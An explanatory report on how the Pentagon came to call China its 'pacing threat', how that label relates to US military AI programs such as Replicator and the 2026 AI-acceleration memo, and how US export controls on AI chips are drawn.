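# China as the Pentagon's "Pacing Threat" and the Framing of Military AI as a Race

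## How the Pentagon came to call China its pacing threat

A pacing threat is the rival whose capabilities set the standard that a military's planning must meet. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) gave that role to China between 2018 and 2022. Officials and commentators have since cited China's capabilities when arguing for military programs in artificial intelligence (AI) and for limits on the sale of AI chips. People now often conflate the pacing threat with a US–China AI race, but the two ideas have different origins. "Pacing threat" has an older and narrower meaning in defense planning, and for part of its recent history it referred to Russia.

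### What the term means

NIDS, the research institute of the Japanese defense ministry, published one of the more careful explanations of "pacing threat" in September 2021, after Japanese writers had translated the term as "steadily approaching threat" and the like. Those translations mistakenly took "pace" to mean walking at a steady step. Planners use the verb in its other sense, to set the speed at which somebody else goes, so a pacing threat is a rival that sets the pace of American planning.

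In rough outline, planners choose a state, suppose a war with it, and study its forces' numbers, equipment, tactics and organization. From this they work out what their own forces would have to do, such as keep an airfield open under missile attack, and then which weapons, units and bases would let them do it. They mostly leave smaller threats out of the calculation as "lesser included cases," which a force built for the largest threat should be able to handle anyway.

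NIDS quotes a 2020 commentary in the journal *Defense & Foreign Affairs Strategic Policy*, which argued that intentions can change in an instant while capabilities take years to change. This is a reason to measure a rival by its capabilities, since a government that waits for signs of hostile intent may see them only when the war starts, too late to begin designing a submarine. NIDS concludes from this that calling a country the pacing threat does not label it an enemy or assume that it will become one.

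Intentions still affect which country planners treat as a threat. When senators asked General Mark Milley in July 2015 to name the greatest threat to the United States, he said Russia, because its nuclear arsenal could destroy the country. He said he did not know Russia's intent, but then brought up Georgia and Crimea. Planners have to choose a rival before they can measure its capabilities, and few American planners would choose an ally such as France.

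### A worked example: eighteen submarines

A study of how many attack submarines the Navy would need, done before the present argument about China, illustrates the method with numbers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officers of the US armed services, finished it in December 1999. The Pentagon kept the study secret but released a two-page summary, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Submarine Salesmanship*. *Statement of Ronald O'Rourke* (2006), a Congressional Research Service specialist's testimony to a House subcommittee, quoted the study's three main conclusions.

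| What the submarines had to do | Needed in 2015 | Needed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counter the "technologically pacing threat" | 18 of the Virginia class | no figure |
| Answer regional commanders' urgent demands and fight the modeled wars | 55 in all | 62 in all |
| Meet all the highest operational and intelligence demands | 68 in all | 76 in all |

According to NIDS, the pacing threat here was a class of ship, Russia's Akula submarines. In this narrow technical sense, a pacing threat is the best foreign system of a given kind, which an armed service uses to set its own performance targets. The Joint Chiefs wanted eighteen of the Navy's new Virginia-class submarines to counter the Akula. The published conclusions do not include the reasoning that led from the Akula to that number.

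The pacing threat determined how capable 18 of the 55 submarines, about a third, had to be, but it did not determine the size of the fleet. The other 37 were needed for crises, patrols and war plans. A 1992 Joint Staff study set a similar requirement of 51 to 67 submarines, of which 10 to 12 had to be as quiet as the Seawolf class.

Money also limits the size of the fleet. O'Rourke assumed that a submarine serves for 33 years, so maintaining a fleet of 55 takes about 1.67 new boats a year (55/33). In 2006 the Navy's official goal had slipped to 48, and it planned to buy one boat a year until 2012, a rate that would support a fleet of only 33 in the long run. The larger figures of 68 and 76 circulated among submarine advocates but never became official goals. Planners can use a benchmark to work out what would be enough against a given opponent, but Congress and the Navy may still settle for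 less.

### From Russia to China

For more than twenty years after the Cold War, the Pentagon sized its forces for two simultaneous wars against regional states. NIDS dates the return of the great powers to 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and the Pentagon announced what became the Third Offset Strategy, a technology drive in which AI played a large part. In July 2015 General Joseph Dunford, the nominee for chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators that Russia was the greatest threat to national security. The following March the defense secretary, Ashton Carter, named Russia, China, North Korea, Iran and terrorism as the five challenges that now shaped plans and budgets. Carter recalled in a memoir that officials had until then avoided naming Russia and China this way, and that it was controversial to do so.

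The next administration's National Defense Strategy (NDS) reversed the order of the first two. The NDS is the Pentagon's main strategy document and normally appears every four years. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) calls China a "strategic competitor" and describes long-term competitions with China and Russia as the department's "principal priorities". The phrase "pacing threat" does not appear in the summary, though later writers sometimes trace it there. The closest wording is that modernization must address the "scope and pace" of competitors' ambitions and capabilities. The summary is an unclassified synopsis of a secret strategy, so the phrase could still appear in the full version.

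The public text also does not specify which rival sets the standard. It calls for a force that in wartime can defeat aggression by an unnamed "major power" while deterring opportunists elsewhere. Elbridge Colby, who had led the drafting, told senators in January 2019 that the hardest case was a fait accompli, a seizure of territory that would be over before American forces could undo it. He had in mind both a Chinese move on Taiwan and a Russian one on the Baltic states or Poland.

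The Army had to name a pacing threat to write its fighting concept. *The U.S. Army in Multi-Domain Operations, 2028*, issued by the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) in November 2018, takes Russia as the "present pacing threat for technical and tactical purposes". Russia had shown in Georgia, Ukraine and Syria the intent and the means to challenge the United States in the near term. China, with its larger economy and stronger technological base, could overtake Russia's systems in ten to fifteen years, and would then become "the conceptual pacing threat for the Joint Force". TRADOC assumed that the two armies were developing along similar enough lines that solutions to the Russian problem would, with adaptation, work against China in the meantime.

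In a July 2020 message to the force, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, Mark Esper, who had become defense secretary in July 2019, said he had told the services to treat China as "the pacing threat" in all their schools, programs and training. Half the coursework at the National Defense University was to concern China. Future leaders would have to know the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, as Esper's generation had known the Soviets. He repeated the instruction in a speech in Honolulu that August, according to the department. The Washington Examiner's *Mark Esper details ‘vigorous’ Defense Department reorientation to confront China’s rise* quotes a broader version: "I've made China the pacing threat for our armed services". The written order is mainly about education and training, though "programs" could cover much more.

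Under Lloyd Austin, the whole department adopted the phrase to describe China. In written answers for his confirmation hearing on January 19, 2021, Austin told senators that from a defense standpoint China was the pacing threat in most areas. He also praised the 2018 strategy for recognizing competition with China and Russia, so the direction stayed the same under the new party. The budget overview for fiscal 2022, which the Pentagon sent to Congress that May, listed "China as the pacing threat" second among its priorities, after support for the government's response to the pandemic. Russia now shared a category with North Korea, Iran and violent extremists. Dunford had summed up Carter's list as "four plus one" and the 2018 strategy as "two plus three", and NIDS suggests "one plus four" for 2021.

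The Marine Corps went furthest of the services in reorganizing around China. It cut infantry battalions and howitzers, gave up its tank companies, invested in anti-ship missiles, and accepted a supporting role against Russia. The Army, which had armored brigades rotating through Eastern Europe, kept Russia as its near-term benchmark. In April 2021 senators asked General Tod Wolters, the American commander in Europe, whether forces would move from Europe to the Pacific. Wolters answered that whatever deterred Russia also helped to deter China. NIDS plausibly interprets this as resistance to losing troops.

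Some officials also have a budgetary motive for stressing the strongest rival. Commanders around the world want units available today, and their demands tend to crowd out spending on weapons for the 2030s. A formidable opponent with modern equipment helps justify buying those weapons. The Chinese buildup is real, but this motive helps explain why some officials liked the label more than others did.

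### "Pacing challenge" and "acute threat"

The 2022 National Defense Strategy made the ranking official. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet* (2022), which accompanied the classified version to Congress that March, calls China "the pacing challenge for the Department" and says Russia poses "acute threats". It lists the first priority as defending the homeland, "paced to" the threat from China. The public version of the strategy followed in October.

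Officials had used "pacing threat" and "pacing challenge" interchangeably since 2021, and the new wording seems to have changed the tone more than the meaning. Analysts still mix up the two terms. For example, *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes "pacing threat" as the 2022 term for China.

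The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 National Defense Strategy* (2022) appears to base its choice of China on capability. It says China had expanded and modernized nearly every part of the PLA with a view to offsetting American advantages, and was "therefore the pacing challenge". Defense Daily reported that Austin told reporters the department had chosen the word "acute" carefully to describe the threat from Russia, which could not "systemically challenge" the United States over the long term but whose aggression was an immediate and sharp threat. The war in Ukraine had been going on for eight months, yet the Pentagon still set its long-range standard by China. That makes sense only if one separates the question of what U.S. forces must be able to do in ten or twenty years from the question of which country is most dangerous now.

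Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Austin saw naming China as the main threat as one of the biggest differences from the 2018 document. The new document put China alone at the top, whereas the 2018 one had named it alongside Russia.

### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the Pentagon's language hardened, at least in private, when Pete Hegseth, the new defense secretary, issued a classified memo called the Interim National Defense Strategic Guidance. Its wording soon reached the press. *China*, a threat assessment by Kakutani and Zhang (2026) for the conservative Heritage Foundation, quotes the reported text: "China is the Department's sole pacing threat". The "sole pacing scenario" was to deny China a fait accompli seizure of Taiwan while defending the US homeland. The memo reduced Colby's two cases of 2019 to one and applied the term "pacing" to a scenario as well as a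 country.

The public strategy released ten months later was quite different. By then the administration was calling the Defense Department the Department of War, though its legal name is unchanged. The U.S. Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), dated January 23, puts defense of the homeland first, including the border and the Western Hemisphere, and deterrence of China second, "through strength, not confrontation". It does not mention Taiwan or use the words "pacing" or "competitor". Its stated aim is to keep China from dominating the United States or its allies, without trying to "strangle or humiliate" China, and to reach a "decent peace" that Beijing could also accept.

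Readers disagreed about how much had changed. Bloomberg Government headlined its article *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026). Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, complained in Semafor's *Debatable* that the strategy downplayed the threat and that its most glaring omission was Taiwan. The Human Security Centre, by contrast, published an argument that the approach to China had continued. With Russia reduced to a "persistent but manageable" threat to NATO's eastern members, China stands alone as what the strategy calls "the most powerful state relative to us since the 19th century".

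The case for continuity is stronger when it comes to planning. The strategy commits the department to a "strong denial defense" along the First Island Chain, the line of islands off China's coast that includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines. Only a force built with the PLA in mind could provide that. CSIS finds that the strategy does not treat a conventional war with Russia or North Korea as a major driver of American forces, and that homeland missions, though prominent, occupy less than one percent of military personnel. That leaves China as the standard for planning the force.

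But the Navy's deployments are evidence on the other side. By CSIS's count, the buildup against Venezuela had drawn about 38 percent of the Navy's ships under way into the Caribbean, leaving fewer available for the Pacific.

Trade may explain more of the 2026 strategy's tone than any new estimate of the PLA does. Washington was negotiating with Beijing through the autumn of 2025, and internal debates about China reportedly delayed both the strategy and the White House's December National Security Strategy. It is unclear whether a classified version of the 2026 strategy exists, and so whether the Pentagon still uses "pacing threat" internally. The phrase remains in use outside the Pentagon. Kakutani and Zhang opened their March 2026 assessment with the previous year's guidance.

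### Objections to the label

"Pacing threat" has no settled definition. It has referred to a class of submarine, an army and a country, and the variant "pacing scenario" has referred to an invasion. When the Pentagon made China the pacing challenge in 2022, it gave its reason but did not define the phrase. Planners can argue that this looseness is harmless because a pacing threat is whatever a planning body selects for its own purpose. TRADOC did state its purpose, and the Marines and the Army could reasonably select different rivals for different jobs.

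This argument is fair, but it supports using the term only when someone actually derives a requirement from the rival. The Joint Chiefs did so in 1999, and outsiders could at least dispute the number eighteen. CSIS observes that the public 2022 strategy contains no numbers except dates. An official who justifies a program by calling China the pacing threat has not yet shown that the program responds to anything the PLA can do.

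A second complaint is that people read a planning term as a judgment of China's intentions. Planners have fairly consistently answered that their doctrine puts capabilities ahead of intent. Austin limited his judgment to defense planning with the phrase "from a defense standpoint", and the White House's interim guidance of March 2021 allowed for cooperation with China where it served American interests. The U.S. Department of Defense wrote of the People's Republic of China (PRC) in the 2022 strategy, "Conflict with the PRC is neither inevitable nor desirable."

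Yet in his covering letter to the same document, Austin ranks China first because of its "increasingly coercive actions" and "clearly stated intentions" as well as its military growth. The ranking therefore rests partly on a judgment about China's intent. Readers who take the label as an accusation may be misreading the theory of the pacing threat, but their reading is consistent with the letter.

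The third objection concerns threats other than China. An analyst at the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, called the 2022 strategy "a conceptual muddle", with a separate label for each of many dangers and no convincing answer to them. The 2026 strategy dropped the labels but drew a similar complaint. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites a Stimson expert who argues that the new strategy ranks threats by importance and then implies that the United States can deal with all of them at once.

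Under the 2022 strategy, the department would remain able to handle short crises. During a major war, it would discourage opportunists with allies, nuclear weapons, and forces not tied down in the main fight, such as cyber and space units. The strategy also acknowledged that shifting resources toward the top priority "will inevitably affect risk profiles in other areas", and that its threat assessments might prove too high or too low. The 2026 strategy hands responsibility for most of those other areas to allies.

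The assumption that a force built for the pacing threat can also handle lesser threats holds up well on quality, since a submarine that can deal with the best Russian boat can presumably deal with a worse one. It fails on numbers, because a submarine in the Pacific cannot also be in the Mediterranean. For that reason, the Joint Chiefs asked for at least 55 submarines, even though they had found that eighteen would be enough to meet the pacing threat.

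## Military AI programs planned against China

In November 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset Strategy in a speech at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library. In Pentagon usage, an offset is a technical advantage that makes up for an opponent's strength elsewhere, often in numbers. Hagel began the strategy to counter the forces that China and Russia had been modernizing, as NIDS points out, though commentators tend to remember it for its attention to AI.

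The U.S. Department of Defense continued its push for military AI in its 2018 strategy, promising in the public summary to "invest broadly" in military uses of autonomy, AI and machine learning, and to adopt commercial breakthroughs quickly. The department also warned that many of the new technologies would come from private companies, so rival states and armed groups could get them too, which might erode American superiority in conventional weapons. When rivals have access to the same technology, a military gains an advantage mainly by putting it to use first, and Pentagon officials have argued for speed on roughly those grounds ever since.

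### Why a pacing threat favors new weapons

Kathleen Hicks, a defense analyst who became deputy secretary in 2021, described the Pentagon's budget problem as an "iron triangle of painful tradeoffs" among capacity (how many units there are), readiness (how fit they are to fight now) and capability (how good their weapons are). Under a fixed budget, spending more on one leaves less for the others. A pacing threat leads planners to shift money toward capability, because they measure their forces against the strongest opponent they may face years from now.

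Hicks warned in 2020 that officials looking for savings tend to cut research and development, which has fewer domestic defenders than existing units and weapons orders, and that the force then becomes obsolete. In March 2021, the heads of the Air Force and the Marine Corps, Charles Q. Brown and David Berger, argued that the services had come to equate readiness with having units available immediately. They said the services were spending heavily on maintaining old equipment and on many small missions in places where no enemy could seriously contest them. Brown and Berger wanted the Pentagon to count readiness for future wars as well. NIDS notes that the small missions have continued.

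### Replicator

Hicks announced Replicator, the best-known program built on this reasoning, on August 28, 2023. It was meant to help overcome China's biggest advantage, mass, which she described as "more ships, more missiles, more people", according to The Japan Times (2023). The United States would field large numbers of "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning drones, boats and other machines that were cheap enough to lose and could operate with little human control.

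The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains how cheap machines are supposed to offset a larger force. They spread combat power over many platforms, so losing one matters less, and they are harder to find and destroy than a few large ships. They can also make defense cost more than the attack. An opponent that fires a $2 million missile at a $50,000 drone spends forty times the drone's price. Autonomy would let the machines act together, though coordinated swarms would probably need further advances in AI or communications.

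With Replicator, the United States was trying to offset Chinese mass with cheap drones, a field where China already had the factories. Such a contest favors whoever can build the most drones, and the Chinese company DJI had "all but cornered" the commercial market for small ones, Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, write in *Move Fast and Scale*, their June 2026 history of the program. They treat DJI's position as a reason for Replicator, which was meant to stimulate an American industry that Chinese competition had crowded out.

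The program also had motives other than China. By the same account, Replicator began in June 2023 as a plan to reform procurement by forcing one urgent project through the bureaucracy. An adviser first presented it to Hicks as a "Trojan Horse", before anyone had settled on drones. Hicks chose them because she thought the services had neglected them for decades and because Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight a war with China, was asking for them. Officials also drew on the war in Ukraine, where observers estimated that Ukrainians were using as many as 10,000 cheap systems a month.

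Hicks set the target when she announced Replicator in August 2023, and repeated it in a second speech in early September. The Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) quotes it as "multiple thousands" of systems in several domains, such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months, which put the deadline in August 2025. She said the Pentagon would use existing funds and programs rather than ask for new money in fiscal 2024.

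In March 2024 she put the cost at about $1 billion, split roughly equally over two years. The Congressional Research Service lists a request to move $300 million of fiscal 2023 money, $200 million in appropriations for 2024 and a request for $500 million for 2025. These total $1 billion, but the first two may overlap. Hicks and Sherman recount that Senate appropriators took money the Pentagon had offered to move and put it into the 2024 bill. They add that the public figure for that year, "more than $200,000,000", was deliberately lower than the real one, to avoid revealing which weapons the Pentagon was buying.

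The first systems reached troops in the spring of 2024. T.S. Allen ran this part of Replicator at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. In the summer of 2025, he said that his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" by the time he left. Thousands more were on contract and still in production. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) reports that the Pentagon declined to give its own figures. The Congressional Research Service also reports that only hundreds were in the field by summer 2025, apparently based on Allen's remarks.

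Allen left in June, about two months before the deadline, so his count is not quite final. Hicks and Sherman, who left office that January believing the program was on track, write that they cannot say whether it met its goal. Public evidence suggests it was well short of the goal by August 2025, though the remaining orders may have made up the difference later.

It is also unclear whether Replicator's systems suit a war with China. Those the Pentagon has confirmed include the Switchblade 600, a small munition that circles before it strikes, and several light drones. The Congressional Research Service questions whether Replicator's systems have enough range for the Pacific and can cope with its weather, and the Pentagon's inspector general opened an investigation into these matters in July 2024. At the first meeting of senior leaders on Replicator, the commands for the Middle East and Latin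 America also offered lists of systems they wanted. Short-range drones may well be more useful in those regions than around Taiwan. If so, a program justified by the largest threat would produce weapons best suited to smaller ones, reversing the usual assumption that weapons built for the largest threat will cover smaller ones incidentally.

### From Replicator to a drone command

The second phase of Replicator had less to do with China. In September 2024 Austin focused it on defending bases and troops against small drones. According to Hicks and Sherman, he had in mind attacks by Iran and its proxies, Russia's use of Iranian drones in Ukraine, and unexplained flights over American bases. Hegseth moved this work to a new joint task force in August 2025.

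The original drone program moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) attributes Replicator's troubles to congressional criticism of its slow progress and to the lack of a permanent home or steady funding. The work continued, and Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, said "It's alive" when asked about Replicator in December 2025.

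Hegseth next planned a subordinate command for autonomous warfare. On September 30, 2026, he announced a larger Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programs into a single headquarters under a four-star officer. The team setting it up is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which outnumbered English archers beat a French army in heavy armor.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the team's one-page plan of November 30. The team is to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by December 31, and the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. The command should begin operating by October 1, 2027. A new combatant command needs authorization in law, but the two officials who signed the memo noted that Hegseth could delegate existing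 powers if Congress did not act. They described the command's mission as building affordable unmanned forces quickly "while winning the cost exchange". That was one of the main arguments for Replicator, but the mission statement, as Vincent quotes it, does not mention China.

### What the budget figures count

The sums have grown enormously, though less than some headlines suggest. The table draws on the sources already named and, for the fiscal 2027 request, on Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) and *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), and the trade publication MeriTalk.

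| Fiscal year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | More than $200 million | Publicly acknowledged appropriations for Replicator |
| 2025 | $500 million | The Pentagon's request for Replicator |
| 2026 | $225.9 million | Money DAWG received |
| 2027 | $54.6 billion | The request for DAWG, of which $1 billion is in the base budget |
| 2027 | $74.2 billion | The request for drones, defenses against drones, and other autonomous or remotely operated systems |
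| 2027 | $58.5 billion | The request for AI and joint command and control, including $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal" |
| 2027 | $102.5 billion | The request for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" within mandatory funds |

The rows for 2024 to 2026 cover only one program and its successor, not all of the Pentagon's spending on AI. The rows for 2027 overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice. The $74.2 billion includes $53.6 billion for "drone dominance". The DAWG request, without its $1 billion in the base budget, is exactly the same amount, so this is probably the same money.

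DAWG's request is about 240 times what it received the year before. ExecutiveGov reports that total funding for drones and counter-drone systems would triple, which implies that the Pentagon was already spending about $25 billion on them in 2026. Much of DAWG's increase may therefore reflect money gathered under one heading. Most of the increase also appears to depend on the $350 billion in mandatory funds, which Congress would have to provide outside the annual defense appropriations. Congress may grant much less than the Pentagon requested.

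The wider budget shows the shift that Hicks, Brown and Berger wanted. By the Department of War's figures, research and procurement would make up 52.2 percent of the 2027 budget, up from 39.5 percent in 2024, while operation and maintenance would fall from 38.4 to 29.7 percent. But the total budget would grow by about 42 percent in a year, and spending on core readiness would rise by nearly 20 percent. With that much new money, the Pentagon could modernize without making the painful tradeoffs that naming a pacing threat is supposed to help it settle.

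### The January 2026 AI strategy

In a six-page memo dated January 9, 2026, Hegseth set out how he wanted the Pentagon to use AI. It was the department's third strategy in four years for speeding up AI, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The memo (Department of War, 2026) orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and starts seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months.

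Three of the projects concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, to help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to striking a target. Ender's Foundry is for simulations. Two more projects concern intelligence. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant is meant to make deterrence more active, though there is little detail in the memo about how. Of the last two, GenAI.mil would give the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models, and Enterprise Agents would automate office work.

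Hegseth calls military AI a race and at one point an "arms race", but he names no rival country. He refers to "adversaries" and "the enemy" and says the United States already leads them. A classified annex may be more specific. In the public text, "the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector drives the race.

This leads to the memo's most exact requirement, that the Pentagon be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth makes this a primary criterion for buying them. In 1999 the Joint Chiefs worked out how many American submarines were needed by starting from a Russian one, whereas Hegseth's deadline depends on when American AI companies release their models. Those companies, rather than the PLA, therefore set the pace for this requirement.

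### Speed and testing

In the same memo, Hegseth tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system reliably does what people intend. Hegseth does not define the word and could have meant agreement among Pentagon offices, but the technical meaning is hard to rule out because the memo is about fielding AI models.

The case for speed is partly that the military can learn from using new systems. Hegseth wants troops to use them early, report problems within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". A model can be out of date by the time a long approval process ends. Troops can also die while waiting for equipment. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Defense Secretary Robert Gates rushed thousands of mine-resistant vehicles to the troops over his officials' objections, and casualties among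 those riding in them were about 75 percent lower than among those in Humvees.

Hicks and Sherman's example also shows the limits of the argument. The vehicle program relied only on proven technologies, as government auditors noted at the time, so the risk Gates took was more about money and factories than about whether the vehicles would work. New AI models are not proven in that way. For Replicator, Hicks ran the usual approvals at the same time instead of one after another, and she insisted that this was different from building jets before finishing the design.

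In his memo, Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers" to be eliminated, and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not set by law. The memo requires measures of how fast the projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. It sets no measure of how often or how badly systems fail, although an official could perhaps include errors under mission effects.

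The 30-day rule makes the problem harder. A test result applies to the model tested, and its replacement may behave differently. If models change every few months, the Pentagon must either test very quickly or rely on results from an earlier version.

Congress has kept some checks in place. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for program managers by Courtney, a Navy officer, discusses the memo's demand for speed alongside the binding requirements of the defense law for fiscal 2026. Both armed services committees included provisions on AI governance and on the oversight and assessment of models in their versions of that law, according to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive requirements set by law, but it can waive the Pentagon's internal rules, including its directive on autonomous weapons.

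Speed is easier to defend for some of the seven projects than for others. The memo applies the same rule to an AI model that drafts office documents and to a system that helps choose targets. Drafting mistakes usually do little harm and someone will probably notice them, but a targeting mistake may do serious harm and go unnoticed.

### Did the spending follow the benchmark?

The public record contains very little evidence that China's military AI set the standard for these programs. Officials rarely describe what the PLA can do with AI and then work out what the United States needs in response. Hicks based her case on Chinese ships, missiles and troops, which are reasons to want more firepower but not evidence of what Chinese AI can do. The target of "multiple thousands" came partly from her staff's estimate of which American systems would be mature enough to build within two years. Hegseth's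 memo and the overview of the 2027 budget contain no estimate of Chinese military AI. Secret documents may contain one, since Replicator's designers classified its details to hide them from the PLA.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the funding simply to competition with China. Replicator received about $1 billion over two years while Austin's Pentagon was calling China the pacing challenge. The $54.6 billion request came after the 2026 strategy had dropped the word "pacing" and softened its language on China. The Department of War's overview of that budget calls drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation" and does not name a rival. The Department of the Air Force (2026), explaining its share to Congress, put defense of the homeland first and cited shortfalls that a recent operation, Epic Fury, had exposed.

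Defenders of the China explanation can reasonably point out that the 2026 strategy still commits the Pentagon to a denial defense in the western Pacific, and that Paparo's command remains the main customer for Replicator's drones. Hegseth told Congress in 2025 that the thousands of additional systems planned for fiscal 2026 would "further strengthen our deterrence in the Indo-Pacific". While it is negotiating with Beijing, the government may prefer to buy the weapons without naming China as the reason.

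Hicks probably put drones for the Pacific first because of China. China explains much less of the size of the 2027 request, which also partly reflects the drone wars in Ukraine and the Middle East and the president's desire for a $1.5 trillion military budget.

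## US export controls on AI chips

The United States uses export controls to limit what China can obtain, in addition to buying drones to strengthen its own forces. These controls require a government license to sell certain goods or technology abroad, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes them. BIS issued its most important rule on AI on October 7, 2022, about three weeks before the Pentagon published the strategy that named China the pacing challenge.

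### What the October 2022 rule restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) requires a license to sell China advanced AI chips or computers that contain them. Sellers also need a license for many other goods if they know the goods will go into a Chinese supercomputer. The bureau defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 million billion 64-bit calculations a second, or twice as many at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. The rule also covers equipment for making advanced chips and limits how Americans may help Chinese factories make them. The bureau said it would normally refuse these licenses, with some leeway for factories in China that belong to American or allied companies.

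The controls also cover goods made outside the United States. If a foreign factory makes an advanced chip with certain American software or machinery, the chip needs an American license before it can go to China. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts rely on American technology but are made abroad, so a control on American exports alone would miss them.

BIS justified the controls mainly on military grounds. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, to improve autonomous systems for radar and electronic warfare, and to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. Its most specific example concerned supercomputers rather than AI. China's National University of Defense Technology had built two TianHe machines with American processors, and the US government believed China used them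 in nuclear weapons work. BIS listed military uses of AI but did not identify a particular system or its chips.

These reasons do not by themselves justify restricting sales to a whole country, since the United States already had controls on particular military buyers. BIS justified the wider restriction by pointing to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's effort to remove barriers between civilian and military research and industry. Sellers often cannot tell where a chip will end up, so a control that depends on their knowing the buyer's purpose will fail. This is a good argument about enforcement, but a large drawback is that the controls fall on every Chinese buyer, including the many with no military connection.

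### From staying ahead to holding China back

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the thinking behind the rule three weeks earlier, in a speech at a technology summit on September 16 (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

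Under the older approach, China could buy better chips as the best American chips improved, so the gap between the two stayed roughly constant. If Washington instead keeps the export limit fixed while American companies continue improving their chips, the gap widens every year.

In pacing, planners take the rival's capability as given and arrive at a finite requirement, such as the Joint Chiefs' eighteen submarines. Sullivan's policy instead tries to reduce the rival's capability, and its goal of a lead "as large as possible" has no stopping point. The policy also depends more on a judgment of the rival's intent, because a government can measure itself against a neutral country but has little reason to hold one back.

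Still, the two policies can support each other. The Pentagon does not have to pay to counter capabilities that the PLA fails to acquire, so someone who accepts China as the pacing threat could favor export controls as a cheap way to reduce what the US military needs. But the designation does not by itself imply export controls. One could equally accept it and conclude that the Pentagon should buy more computing power instead.

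### Which chips cross the line

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if it combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, responded by making versions for China with slower connections, the A800 and H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by dropping the connection test. The main test became a single quantity, total processing performance (TPP):

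TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. The official formula counts multiply-and-add steps and doubles them, which gives the same figure as a manufacturer's data sheet. BIS set the main threshold at 4,800. In its example, a chip reaches the threshold with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

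Nvidia advertises the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the speed. BIS excludes sparsity, so the formula uses 1,979 trillion. The table applies the formula to Nvidia's published speeds for three chips.

| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations a second | TPP | Share of the 4,800 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 104% |
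| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 49% |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 330% |

The A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip until 2022, exceeds the export-control threshold by only four percent. BIS seems to have set the threshold just below the performance of this American product. It did not publish any calculation of how much computing power the PLA would need for a given weapon.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision and fitted it closely to the rule. Slower chips can also need a license under a second test, which uses performance density, or TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. This test covers data-center chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP is 2,368, which is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Its area is about 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 2.9 (2,368/814),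 below the 3.2 threshold.

TPP measures arithmetic, but a chip running a finished AI model often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The H20 reads its memory about twice as fast as an A100, so it was much better at running models than one would expect from its TPP. This became the main argument for restricting it.

### The reversals on the H20 and H200

Nvidia told investors in April 2025 that the US government now required a license for the H20. In July the company said that officials had promised to grant the licenses. In August President Trump said Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

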